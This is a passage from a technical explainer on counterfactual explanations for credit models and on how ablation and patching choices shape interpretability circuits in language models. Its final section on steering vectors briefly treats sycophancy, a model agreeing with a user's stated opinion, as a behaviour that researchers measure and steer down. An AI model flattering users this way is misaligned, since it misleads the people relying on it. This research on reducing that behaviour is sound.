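The third reveals the bias in an explanation addressed to a white student. A search for the single closest counterfactual would have returned only the exam score, because just 6% of the students in the data were black and the distance measure therefore treated a change of race as large. (Russell used a logistic regression rather than a neural network, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.) The method also doesn't add unhelpful explanations to lengthen a list. For a student with a very low exam score, it returned one explanation, because only a better score would have helped.

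The lists get worse as they get longer. On data from FICO, a credit-scoring company, one applicant's first explanation changed three features and the last changed thirteen. Russell explains that a few large changes can bring an input almost to the decision boundary. The method then keeps those changes in every later counterfactual and switches trivial features on and off. He recommends shortening the list before showing it to anyone, so someone has to choose the cutoff.

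### Diversity has several meanings

In a review of these methods, Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, found that researchers mean different things by "diverse". They distinguish three meanings:

- **Diversity in feature values.** The counterfactuals lie far apart. DiCE works this way.
- **Diversity in actions.** The counterfactuals ask the person to do different things, such as earning more or paying off debts. The review puts Russell's method here.
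- **Diversity in criteria.** The counterfactuals strike different balances between the qualities of a good explanation. One might change as little as possible, while another stays closer to what real applicants look like.

Diversity in feature values can conflict with diversity in actions. To our applicant, "£12,000 more income" and "£100,000 more income" are the same action, but they are 7.3 units apart on the scaled distance. "£6,000 more savings" and "three fewer debts" are different actions, but they are only 3 units apart. A method that maximized only diversity in feature values would choose the first pair, which is useless to her. The distance penalty in DiCE prevents this, but the diversity term doesn't.

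Laugel and colleagues argue that diversity helps people only if they can see it and use it to choose. People can do this when counterfactuals suggest different actions. They can also do it when counterfactuals reflect different criteria that concern the user, but mostly not when the criteria concern something like the density of the training data, which nobody can see by looking at a counterfactual. Laugel and colleagues conclude that diversity in feature values, which 24 of the 33 methods in their overview are designed to produce, doesn't meet a need that users have, except when engineers want to debug a model.

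Some evidence suggests that giving people several explanations helps. Laugel and colleagues cite a user study by Bove and others in which people who received more than one explanation understood a classifier better and were more satisfied. This evidence doesn't settle which kind of diversity the explanations should have.

### Why one counterfactual can't always be stable

People with almost the same data would expect almost the same explanation. In *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, Leofante and Potyka (2023) show that a method that returns only the closest counterfactual can't guarantee that they will get one.

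Suppose a model refuses everyone whose value on some feature lies strictly between 0 and 10. The closest accepted value is 0 for an applicant at 4.9 and 10 for an applicant at 5.1, so her explanation is that she needs a lower value and his is that he needs a higher one. The applicants differ by 0.2 and the values in their explanations differ by 10, which is 50 times as much. That ratio grows without limit as the applicants approach the midpoint from opposite sides. A better search algorithm doesn't help, because both explanations already give the closest accepted value.

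A method can fix this by returning *every* counterfactual whose distance from the input is at most ε more than the smallest possible distance. If two applicants get the same decision and differ by less than ε/2, each applicant's closest counterfactual is also in the other's set. This follows from the triangle inequality. If the applicants differ by δ, their smallest distances to a counterfactual differ by at most δ, and the first applicant's closest counterfactual is at most δ further from the second applicant than from the first. Its distance from the second applicant therefore exceeds that applicant's smallest distance by at most 2δ, which is less than ε.

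With ε = 0.5, the applicant at 4.9 gets every counterfactual from −0.5 to 0 and from 10 to 10.3. The applicant at 5.1 gets every counterfactual from −0.3 to 0 and from 10 to 10.5. Both sets include 0 and 10.

The guarantee covers only the closest counterfactuals, because those near the edge of the tolerance can drop out after the smallest change in the input. The sets are also far too large. Each of the two above has infinitely many members, nearly all redundant, though "0 or 10" would have told both applicants what they needed. Leofante and Potyka therefore build a short list one candidate at a time, discarding any too similar to those already chosen. They report that this list was more robust than the sets DiCE returned, did better on their other measures and took less time to compute. The proof applies to the full set, so the evidence for the short list is experimental.

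So diversity can make explanations more numerous and also more stable when the applicant's data changes slightly. This stability doesn't protect her if the bank changes its model.

### Merging criteria into one score

Researchers use "aggregation" for at least three operations on counterfactuals, and each addresses a different problem. The most common is combining several criteria into one score, which is easy to overlook. A good counterfactual should be close to the original, change few features, look like a real applicant and suggest something the person can do. No counterfactual is best on all four criteria, so most methods return the one with the best combined score.

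Laugel and colleagues tested how much the method of combining criteria matters. For one input from each of two datasets, they used only two criteria: closeness to the input and the density of training data around the counterfactual. They combined these using several methods from the literature, including a weighted sum, minimising distance among points in dense regions, and maximising density among nearby points. The resulting counterfactuals were scattered across the data and lay near different parts of the decision boundary.

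Laugel and colleagues observe that researchers usually justify their criteria but rarely defend the rule for combining them. A weighted sum can also produce a compromise that fully satisfies none of the criteria. If one criterion is that the advice respects cause and effect, a person who receives the result cannot tell that the method gave up some of this for a shorter distance. This kind of aggregation produces a single answer by making the choice inside a formula, where few people will look. It gives the applicant no extra options and leaves the lender as much discretion as before.

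### Merging counterfactuals into feature importances

Another kind of aggregation counts how often each feature appears in a long list of counterfactuals. The result is a short ranking of features, which is easier to read than the list.

Aggregating explanations into feature importances loses the part people can act on, which is the combinations of changes that would work. Suppose one bank would approve an applicant if she improved either her income and savings or her debts and length of employment. Another bank would approve her if she improved either her income and debts or her savings and length of employment. At each bank, every feature appears in one of the two explanations, so the importances are identical. But if she improves only her income and savings, only the first bank will approve her. SHAP weights had the same defect in the Lending Club example.

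The counts also depend on the search. A method that adds unnecessary changes to its counterfactuals will make irrelevant features look important, and a lender that leaves some counterfactuals off the list will make relevant features look unimportant. Feature importances may still be useful to an engineer who wants a rough picture of what a model responds to.

### Counterfactuals that hold for several models

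The third kind of aggregation deals with model multiplicity, where a counterfactual for one model may fail on another equally accurate model. *Recourse under Model Multiplicity via Argumentative Ensembling* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) studies how to combine both the models' decisions and their counterfactuals.

In their example, models 1, 2 and 3 refuse a loan applicant, and models 4 and 5 approve. Each model has one counterfactual, a change that would reverse that model's decision. The majority vote refuses the loan, but it is unclear which counterfactual the bank should send. The counterfactuals from models 1 and 3 don't work on model 2, and the one from model 2 doesn't work on model 1. No counterfactual therefore works on all three models that refused, and if the bank sends all three counterfactuals anyway, each fails on at least one of those models.

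Jiang and colleagues list six properties that a solution, meaning a selection of models and counterfactuals, ought to have:

- *Non-emptiness*: it contains at least one model and one counterfactual.
- *Non-triviality*: it contains more than one model.
- *Model agreement*: its models all make the same decision about the applicant.
- *Majority vote*: that decision is the one most of the original models made.
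- *Counterfactual validity*: every selected counterfactual works on every selected model.
- *Counterfactual coherence*: a model is in the selection exactly when its own counterfactual is.

These can conflict. Suppose the counterfactual from each of the three refusing models failed on the other two. Any selection that kept the majority's decision and used more than one model would then have to either include a counterfactual that fails on a selected model or leave out a selected model's counterfactual.

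*Argumentative ensembling*, their own method, does not use the majority vote. It borrows from computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents conflicting information as a graph of arguments that support or attack each other. In this method, the models and the counterfactuals are the arguments.

1. Each model and its own counterfactual support each other.
2. Two models attack each other if they make different decisions. A model and a counterfactual attack each other if the counterfactual doesn't work on that model.
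3. The user may rank the models, for example by accuracy. An attack from a lower-ranked model, or from its counterfactual, on a higher-ranked one doesn't count.
4. The method looks for sets that contain no internal attacks and can answer every attack from outside with an attack of their own. It returns the largest.

| Property | Send all counterfactuals from the majority | Send only those valid for the whole majority | Argumentative ensembling |
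|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emptiness | yes | no | yes |
| Non-triviality | under conditions | under conditions | under conditions |
| Model agreement | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority vote | yes | yes | no |
| Counterfactual validity | no | yes | yes |
| Counterfactual coherence | yes | no | yes |

In the example, argumentative ensembling returns models 4 and 5 with their counterfactuals, so the applicant gets the loan although three of the five models refused it. This odd outcome comes from ranking the models by accuracy, not from the conflict between the six properties, since models 1 and 3 with their two counterfactuals would have satisfied all six. Model 2 has an accuracy of 87%, against 85% and 86% for models 1 and 3, so it may attack their counterfactuals and they may not attack back. The method therefore rejects that set, and whether the applicant gets the loan depends on a difference of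 one or two percentage points in accuracy.

Jiang and colleagues tested the three methods on data about home-equity credit, reoffending and credit risk. For each dataset they trained 150 neural networks and drew sets of 10, 20 or 30. When they kept all the counterfactuals from the majority's models, each was valid on average for only 53% to 76% of those models. When they kept only counterfactuals valid for the whole majority, 34% to 70% of people got none. Argumentative ensembling always found counterfactuals that were valid for all the models it selected, but it selected only 31% to 58% of the models. When the models weren't ranked, its decisions matched the majority's in 94% to 99% of cases, and its accuracy was mostly similar. When they were ranked by accuracy, the match fell to 82.5% in one of the credit-risk experiments, so requiring a consistent explanation changed more than one decision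 in six.

### Asking for agreement from nearly every model

A bank can't train every model it might use next year. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, replace the list of models with a region. For a linear model, they start from the best weights θ̂ and consider all the weights θ whose loss is at most ε worse, which is the Rashomon set. They approximate this set by an ellipsoid:

$$\tfrac12(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top H(\theta-\hat\theta)\le\varepsilon$$

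H is the Hessian, which describes how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from the best ones. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply, because the data constrain the weights tightly there, and wide in directions where the loss is flat, because many different weights fit about equally well.

The lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to a counterfactual x′ then has an exact formula, and the method looks for the closest x′ whose lowest score still reaches the threshold t:

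$$\hat\theta^\top x'-\sqrt{2\varepsilon\,x'^\top H^{-1}x'}\;\ge\;t$$

The square root is a safety margin. Suppose two features both have a weight of 0.5, with t = 0.45 and ε = 0.02, and H is diagonal with entries 100 and 4. The counterfactuals (1, 0) and (0, 1) both score 0.5 under the best model. The margin is √(0.04/100) = 0.02 for the first and √(0.04/4) = 0.1 for the second. Their lowest scores are therefore 0.48 and 0.40, and only the first stays above t. The method favours changes to features whose effect is well established by the data.

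Turbal and colleagues report that ElliCE found more robust counterfactuals than competing methods and was ten to a thousand times faster. Its guarantee covers the ellipsoid, which approximates the Rashomon set. For neural networks, it covers only changes to the last layer, so a bank that retrains its whole network could end up with a model the guarantee doesn't cover.

Demanding that every model agree can make the advice expensive, because one eccentric model may require a much larger change. The *entropic risk*, a measure from mathematical finance, allows something less strict. If ℓᵢ is the number of points by which a counterfactual falls short on model i, negative when it passes, the entropic risk over m models is

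$$\rho_\theta=\frac1\theta\log\Bigl(\frac1m\sum_i e^{\theta \ell_i}\Bigr)$$

In this formula θ is a positive number that sets how cautious the rule is, not a model's weights. When θ is near zero, ρ is close to the average shortfall, and as θ grows, ρ approaches the shortfall on the worst model. Suppose a counterfactual passes four models by 2 points each and misses on the fifth by 1 point, and the rule accepts it if ρ is at most 0. At θ = 1 the risk is −0.43, so the rule accepts the counterfactual, but at θ = 3 the risk is 0.46 and the rule rejects it. Someone therefore has to choose θ to set the trade-off between average and worst-case shortfall, and an applicant who acts on the counterfactual accepted at θ = 1 is still refused if the fifth model makes the decision.

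### Agreement between models answers another question

A counterfactual that works on many models is useful to an applicant who will reapply after the bank updates its model, but it doesn't determine which explanation of today's decision she should have received.

Suppose the invented bank has a second, equally accurate model:

score = 0.4 × income + 1.2 × savings − 2 × debts

with the same threshold of 26. Our applicant scores 18 on it, so she is 8 points short instead of 6. She would now pass both models with £20,000 more income, or £7,000 more savings, or four fewer debts. The amounts have gone up, but there are still three ways to get the loan and still no reason in the models to prefer one of them. Turbal and colleagues prove that their robust counterfactual is unique, but it is unique for a given distance measure, as the ordinary closest counterfactual often is. Change the distance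 and another one wins.

Requiring models to agree can also discard true explanations. "You would have got the loan with £12,000 more income" is true of the model that refused her but false of the second model. It is a correct account of what happened, though risky as advice for next year.

The problem is worse if the first model gives men 6 extra points and the second doesn't. "You would have got the loan if you were a man" is then valid for the first model, which made the decision, but not for the second. A method that requires the models to agree would discard this counterfactual, even though she needs it to contest the decision. Moving from one model to many has changed the question from why this model refused her to what would get her approved by every model the bank might plausibly use.

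### Does the lender have less choice?

Of these remedies, diversity does the most to limit a lender's freedom to hide something. Suppose the invented bank favours men and DiCE treats a change of sex as a distance of 1, its default for such features. The best pair of single changes under the scoring in the table is then £12,000 more income and being a man, with a total of −0.39. The applicant would learn about the bias without asking. Similarly, in tests by Mothilal and colleagues, one of the counterfactuals for a black woman who the model predicted would reoffend changed only her race, to white.

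But the lender still controls the settings. DiCE lets its user declare features unchangeable, and Mothilal and colleagues expect people to do this for features such as race. A lender that freezes sex gets a varied and valid set of counterfactuals that never mentions it. The applicant may even trust the set more than a single explanation, because it looks complete. A lender can also hide a feature by asking for only two counterfactuals or by cutting Russell's list off before the item that mentions it.

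A diversity requirement would therefore constrain a lender only if someone else, such as a regulator, fixed the distance measure, the number of counterfactuals and the features that must be allowed to change. Since recourse and contesting a decision call for different features, the same applicant may need two sets of counterfactuals.

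## Why does the circuit depend on the corruption?

Patching can't detect a component whose activation is the same on both prompts, like one that deals only with grammar in the shopping example. Choosing a corruption therefore already limits which components a circuit can contain.

### One model, three circuits

An invented model makes this easy to calculate. Suppose the model's score for "Mary" in the indirect-object task is

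$$\text{output} = 3P + 2D + M$$

where P signals that a name is due, D that a name was repeated, and M which name it was. All three equal 1 on the clean prompt, so the output is 6. Because the output is a weighted sum, replacing one signal lowers it by

$$\text{effect} = \text{weight} \times (\text{clean value} - \text{replacement value})$$

Zero ablation replaces each signal with 0, so the effects are just the weights. Now take a corrupted prompt that removes only the repetition. P and M stay at 1 and D drops to 0, so D is the only signal with any effect. A prompt that changes only the names singles out M in the same way. If the circuit consists of every signal with an effect of at least 0.5, one model has three circuits:

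| Replacement values | Effect of P | Effect of D | Effect of M | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 3 | 2 | 1 | P, D, M |
| Prompt without the repetition | 0 | 2 | 0 | D |
| Prompt with other names | 0 | 0 | 1 | M |

The two corrupted prompts produce circuits with nothing in common. The same is true of the explanations of why the animal is a fly rather than a beetle and why it is a fly rather than a bee.

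Each circuit also passes its own faithfulness test perfectly, but the circuit that contains only D scores lower under the other two corruptions. To test it against the prompt without the repetition, we replace P and M with their values from that prompt. Those values are still 1, so the output stays at 6. With everything corrupted, the output is 4, so F = (6 − 4) / (6 − 4) = 1. Under zero ablation, D alone gives an output of 2, so F is 2/6, or 0.33. With the other names, the output is 5 whether or not we keep D, so F is 0.

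Under mean ablation, the result also depends on the dataset used to compute the mean. If we average over indirect-object prompts, all of which repeat a name, the mean of D is 1 and ablating D has no effect. If we average over prompts with three different names, the mean is 0 and the effect is 2.

In this example, zero ablation finds everything that the corrupted prompts find, but only because of the particular numbers used. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that in additive models like this one, neither the effect of patching a component nor the effect of deleting it limits the other. Patching changes the output in proportion to the difference between the component's values on the two inputs, whereas deleting changes it in proportion to the value on one input.

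The smallest case of the construction used in the proof has two components, each with a weight of 1. On one input, both have the value −0.5, so the output is −1, and the model answers "no" because the output is negative. On the other input, both have the value 1, so the output is 2 and the model answers "yes". Patching either component from the second input into the first raises the output to 0.5 and flips the answer. Deleting either one raises the output only to −0.5, so the answer stays "no". A researcher would therefore call each component decisive if they used patching but dispensable if they used deletion.

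### Choosing what to trace

A researcher can use this dependence deliberately. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from an Italian translation of the prompt shows where the model stores the language. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where it handles the landmark. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" shows where it selects which fact about the landmark to recall.

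They list similar options for the indirect-object task. If the clean prompt contains the names John, Mary and John in that order, the alternatives include:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What patching traces |
|---|---|
| Alice, Bob, Alice | where the model represents the names |
| John, Mary, Mary | which name is the right answer, and its position |
| Mary, John, Mary | which name is the right answer, but not its position |
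| John, Mary, Alice | whether a name occurs twice |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | all the components relevant to the task |

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring, because such changes help identify what each component responds to. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

Using several corruptions can reveal more than using one. In one stylised circuit, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words. If we corrupt only "Nobel", both the head and the neuron matter. If we corrupt only "Peace", the neuron still matters but the head doesn't, since it copies the same word as before. Comparing the two results shows that the head uses only "Nobel", while the neuron uses both words.

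Patching can miss the parts of a circuit that handle information shared by the clean and corrupted prompts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes such a case in small models whose weights are mostly zero, which makes their circuits easier to read. In one task, the model has to continue a line of code differently depending on whether a variable holds a set or a string. The variable's name varied between pairs of prompts but not within a pair, so patching missed the part of the circuit that copies the name to the end of the line. In early experiments, patching made it much easier to get good scores, but the circuits were unsatisfying. This makes sense, because the replacement activations already contain whatever the two prompts share, so a circuit can score well without computing it. The final experiments used mean ablation, which produced more complete circuits.

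### Six choices behind a faithfulness score

The replacement value is only one of the things a researcher has to choose. Miller and colleagues identify six:

- **Granularity:** whether the parts of the model are layers, attention heads and MLPs, or single neurons.
- **Component type:** whether to replace a node, an edge, or a whole path from input to output. Replacing a node affects every later component that reads from it, whereas replacing an edge affects only one.
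- **Value:** zeros, noise, a mean, or an activation from another prompt.
- **Token positions:** whether to replace activations at every position in the text or only at some.
- **Direction:** whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one.
- **Set:** whether to replace the circuit itself or everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

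To see how much this matters, they retested Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit in several ways. Wang and colleagues had replaced nodes with their means at specific token positions and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Replacing edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Replacing activations at every position also lowered the scores. Some combinations scored above 100%. Others scored below 0%, which means the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

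Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, so a test that replaces edges at those positions matches their claim best. The circuit's median score on this test was well above 100%. Miller and colleagues think scores like these would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in the circuit, and might have led them to include different edges.

The score also depended on details that look purely technical. It rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the means. It was also higher when one calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged, instead of averaging the logit differences first. Suppose, for example, that the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 500%, gives 288%.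 A prompt on which the full model's logit difference is close to zero can dominate the result, and some prompts in the real data scored tens of thousands of percent.

The same pattern appears in another circuit, which recalls whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. Replacing every activation in the model with its mean reduces accuracy to chance, about 33%. Replacing every activation with one from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport reduces it to 0%, because the new activations carry a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% when the activations outside it were resampled this way. Resampling replaces the information it removes with other information, which a circuit then has to outweigh. This result doesn't refute the researchers who found the circuit, since they were only trying to locate where the model recalls the fact.

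These 2024 experiments mostly show that the *score* of a fixed circuit depends on the method. They don't show how much the circuit found by a search would change under another method. Later studies have measured this by comparing the circuits found with different methods.

### An edge that belongs to one circuit and not the other

Miller and colleagues give one example in which the right circuit itself changes. It uses Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so we know its algorithm exactly. Their program, X-Proportion, calculates at each position the proportion of characters so far that are x. For the input y, x, z, x, w, it returns 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

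One edge runs from the input to an attention head in the second layer, which uses it only to get each character's position. Positions are the same in every input, so replacing the edge's activation with one from another input changes nothing the head uses, and the edge is not part of the circuit under resampling. Zero ablation destroys the position information and makes the program fail, so the circuit found with that method includes the edge.

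This had already misled people. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced ACDC, had tested three search methods on this model and counted the edge as part of the correct circuit. But all three methods used resampling or an approximation to it, which couldn't detect the edge, so the scoring penalized them for omitting it. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and found that all three perfectly recovered the circuit that is correct under resampling.

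### Does the ablation determine the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude, "The ablation partly determines the task." To say which circuit is best, we need both a set of prompts and a decision about whether working out a character's position is part of calculating the proportion. We should use zero ablation if it is and resample if it isn't. They apply the same reasoning to the indirect-object task. Zero ablation is the right choice if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, while someone who only wants to know how the model picks the right name should use mean ablation. In the invented model, the corresponding decision is whether P belongs to the task.

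The argument has somewhat influenced how researchers specify their experiments. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) evaluates each circuit together with a patching setting, which is a choice of what to replace outside the circuit and where to get the replacement values.

The argument completely resolves the disagreement over X-Proportion. Both circuits are correct, and a researcher who knows the ablation can predict which one a good search will return. The same goes for D and M in the invented model. These are cases of contrast dependence, so they aren't evidence that circuit discovery is unreliable.

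But someone could use the argument to explain away any disagreement, because two ablations always differ in some respect and so could always be said to define different tasks. Averaging over 100 prompts instead of 50 changes the score, though nobody who does this means to study a different task. Similarly, the bank's switch from thousands to tens of thousands of pounds changed the closest counterfactual, though nobody had asked a new question.

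One way to prevent this is to write down beforehand what the replacement is meant to remove. Suppose a researcher wants to know how the model notices a repeated name, and replaces the second "John" with "Alice" in one experiment and with "Susan" in another. Both replacements remove the repetition, so if the circuits differ, it would be strange to conclude that the model has one mechanism for Alice and another for Susan. Either the search is noisy or several circuits are valid answers to the same question. Whether several circuits can be valid for a single fixed corruption is a separate question.

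Zero and mean ablation are harder to judge. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation to measure how necessary and specific circuits are, and repeats the main experiments with mean ablation as a robustness check. This check makes sense only if both ablations are meant to show what happens without these components. For Miller and colleagues, the two ablations can define different tasks. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different claims. If the claim is that a task needs certain heads, zero and mean ablation are two imperfect ways of deleting them, and a different result is a reason to doubt the claim.

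Sometimes the difference comes from an unintended side effect of the corruption rather than a change in the task. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of how models handle low-resource languages, found that faithfulness varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation. In a Llama model, keeping only a comparison set of heads preserved more accuracy on several languages than keeping only the circuit, even though removing the comparison set did much less damage than removing the circuit. The study suggests that the model may have redundant heads, or that zeroing the remaining heads may have removed some that interfered with the right answer.

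In other cases the choice of ablation hardly matters. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that sees sums whose answers are all one too high and has to continue the pattern. Disabling certain heads reduced its accuracy on the off-by-one answers to 0% and raised its accuracy on the ordinary answers to 100%, whether the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with zeros, means or values specific to each prompt. That agreement is good evidence that the heads add the extra one, and that the result isn't an artefact of the replacement.

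### Components that have a backup

Even a well-chosen corruption can miss a component if another component would do the same job. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains this with a standard example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and the bottle shatters. It would have shattered even if only one of them had thrown. So if a cause is something without which the effect wouldn't have happened, neither rock caused the bottle to shatter. Philosophers call cases like this *overdetermination*.

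Patching one component at a time applies the same definition of a cause. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* includes a toy transformer with two heads, x and y, whose output is

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The output is 1 if at least one head outputs 1, and 0 only if both output 0. None of the three search methods identified both heads.

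In *preemption*, by contrast, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have shattered the bottle only if hers had missed. Mueller classifies the backup heads of the indirect-object circuit as preemption because they do little until another head fails. Patching one head at a time finds the main head but misses its backup. When Mueller wrote, researchers had found preemption in large language models but not simultaneous overdetermination. Several causes of one effect usually add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own. It was unclear how often overdetermination would matter.

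A backup can also hide the component it replaces. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. If M in the invented model had such a backup, zeroing M would lower the output by 0.3 instead of 1. That effect is below the threshold of 0.5, so M would drop out of the circuit even though it contributes as much as before.

Testing every combination of components to find all the backups isn't feasible. The smallest GPT-2 model has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets. Preemption allows a shortcut, which is to disable the heads already found and test the others again. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) takes this approach, comparing a head's effect in the intact model with its effect when other heads are disabled. The paper scores each method on how well it ranks the known backup heads of the indirect-object circuit above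 other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary single ablation scored 0.60 when it replaced activations with zeros, 0.75 with means, 0.69 with resampled activations and 0.70 with random noise. The conditional method scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four. So testing heads one at a time caused some of the dependence on the replacement value, and the conditional method removed most of that dependence.

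### Noising and denoising find different structures

Mueller, like Heimersheim and Nanda, recommends using both noising, which shows what is necessary, and denoising, which shows what is sufficient. In the invented model, both change the output by the same amount because the signals add up. If zeros are the corruption, noising P lowers the output from 6 to 3 and denoising it raises the output from 0 to 3.

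Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, compare this additive arrangement with two others. In an AND gate, a component needs all its inputs, and in an OR gate, any one of them is enough. With two inputs, each 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted, patching one of them changes the output as follows:

| How the inputs combine | Noising one input | Denoising one input |
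|---|---|---|
| They add up | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| AND: both needed | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| OR: either is enough | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

The two directions can therefore give different circuits for the same pair of prompts and the same saved activations. Even with the corruption fixed, the circuit can depend on whether we test for necessity or sufficiency.

Chen and colleagues use the mismatch between noising and denoising to sort the edges. Edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates, edges that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find are additive. They checked this classification on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 by removing one or two edges that lead into the same component. For AND gates, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two; for OR gates, removing one did little; and for additive edges, removing two was much worse than removing one. The edges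 into an OR gate almost always came from components with the same function, as one would expect of backups, while AND gates tended to join different functions. If one direction returns many more edges than the other, some additive edges will be misclassified, so Chen and colleagues keep the two circuits about the same size.

They then searched in both directions at once. Removing the combined circuit from the model damaged its performance more than removing a circuit of the same size found by noising alone, which suggests that the combined circuit included backups that noising had missed. The combined circuit also varied less between random seeds, but its faithfulness was about the same. A circuit that contains one input of an OR gate already reproduces the gate's output, so adding the other can't improve the score. Which input a noising search keeps can depend only on the order in which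 it tests them. If ACDC tests A first, it removes A because the output doesn't change, and then it has to keep B. If it tests B first, it keeps A.

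## How different are circuits found under different corruptions?

We chose the numbers in the invented model so that the two corruptions would give circuits with nothing in common. To measure how much circuits change in a real network, researchers have to keep the model and the task fixed, search again with a different corruption, and compare the results. They can compare structure by counting the components that two circuits share. They can also compare function with a *transfer test*, which takes a circuit found under one corruption and measures its faithfulness under another.

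### Four ways to break a repeat in a protein

Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, made both comparisons on ESM-3, a transformer trained on proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually written as a string of letters. Many proteins contain the same segment twice, exactly or with some letters changed. The researchers hid one letter in one copy and had the model fill it in, which it can do by finding the matching letter in the other copy. ESM-3 was right at least 99% of the time when the copies were identical and 79% of the time when they differed slightly.

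The corruption alters the other copy, so that the model can no longer use it. In one example, that copy is KLRHQLSFYGVAFALG, and the four corruptions do this to it:

| Corruption | Altered copy | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Similar amino acids | RIKYEIAYFAISYSIA | the chemical character of each position |
| Dissimilar amino acids, in half the positions | KLRHQDWPDGRWPALI | the other half |
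| Permutation | QLFHYGARFLKLSAVG | which amino acids occur, but not their order |
| Masking | sixteen blanks | only the length |

"Similar" and "dissimilar" are based on BLOSUM62, a standard table that scores how readily one amino acid replaces another in evolution. All four corruptions hurt the model's predictions much more than the same change to a segment that wasn't a copy. For each corruption, Pomerants and colleagues added attention heads and MLPs to the circuit in order of estimated patching effect until it reached 85% faithfulness.

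The corruption with similar amino acids gave the smallest circuits. To compare circuits of different sizes, the researchers measured *recall*, the share of one circuit's components that another circuit also contains. If a circuit of 100 components lies entirely inside one of 200, its recall is 1, although the Jaccard index is 0.5. The smallest circuits lay largely inside the others, especially for the approximate repeats.

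The small circuits stayed about as faithful under the corruptions that produce large circuits, so most of the extra components in the large circuits are probably unnecessary. Contrast dependence could explain the extra components if they processed the chemical character of each amino acid, which masking removes but a similar amino acid would preserve. The small circuits should then do badly in a test that masks the other copy, because the components outside them would lose information that the model needs. Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the corruption affects how compact the circuit is more than which mechanism it captures.

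They repeated the search for single neurons, using the approximate repeats. Of the neurons found with the similar-amino-acid corruption, 83.29% were also found with permutation. The overlap was lower, at 73.5%, among neurons that respond to a group of similar amino acids or to some other biological concept. A corruption based on chemical similarity could have favoured these neurons, so the choice of corruption seems to have had some effect on which of them were found.

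Some of the agreement between the larger circuits was to be expected. A typical circuit for the approximate repeats contains most of the model's MLPs, though only about 158 of its 1,152 attention heads, so any two such circuits will share many components. The transfer test was also lenient, because it kept every connection leaving a chosen component. Makou and colleagues found that, in language models, this kind of test can make a circuit look up to 85 percentage points more accurate than a test that keeps only the selected edges.

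### Contrast text for a steering vector

Researchers can *steer* a model away from some behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, build such vectors from circuits of *features*. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that stands for something interpretable, and a separate network called a sparse autoencoder finds it. Two features from neighbouring layers form an edge on a prompt if both are active and they point in similar directions. The score of an edge is

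$$S = P(\text{edge} \mid \text{target prompts}) - P(\text{edge} \mid \text{contrast prompts})$$

An edge that occurs in 60% of toxic prompts and 10% of harmless ones scores 0.5. The method keeps the 30 highest-scoring edges and averages the directions of their features into one vector per layer. It uses no patching, but the harmless prompts play the same role as a corrupted input because whatever the two sets of prompts share cancels out.

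To see how much the contrast matters, Saadatinia and colleagues kept the target prompts fixed and replaced the contrast prompts. They used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and tested two behaviours: toxic language and sycophancy, here meaning agreement with an opinion the user has expressed. In the table, edge overlap is the Jaccard index with the original circuit. Cosine is 1 when the steering vectors point the same way and 0 when their directions are unrelated. The effect is how far steering lowered the average score for the behaviour.

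| Contrast prompts | Toxicity: edge overlap | Cosine | Effect | Sycophancy: edge overlap | Cosine | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.167 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| New sample of the same kind | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.191 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.014 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.170 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.000 |
| Web pages | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.118 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.000 |

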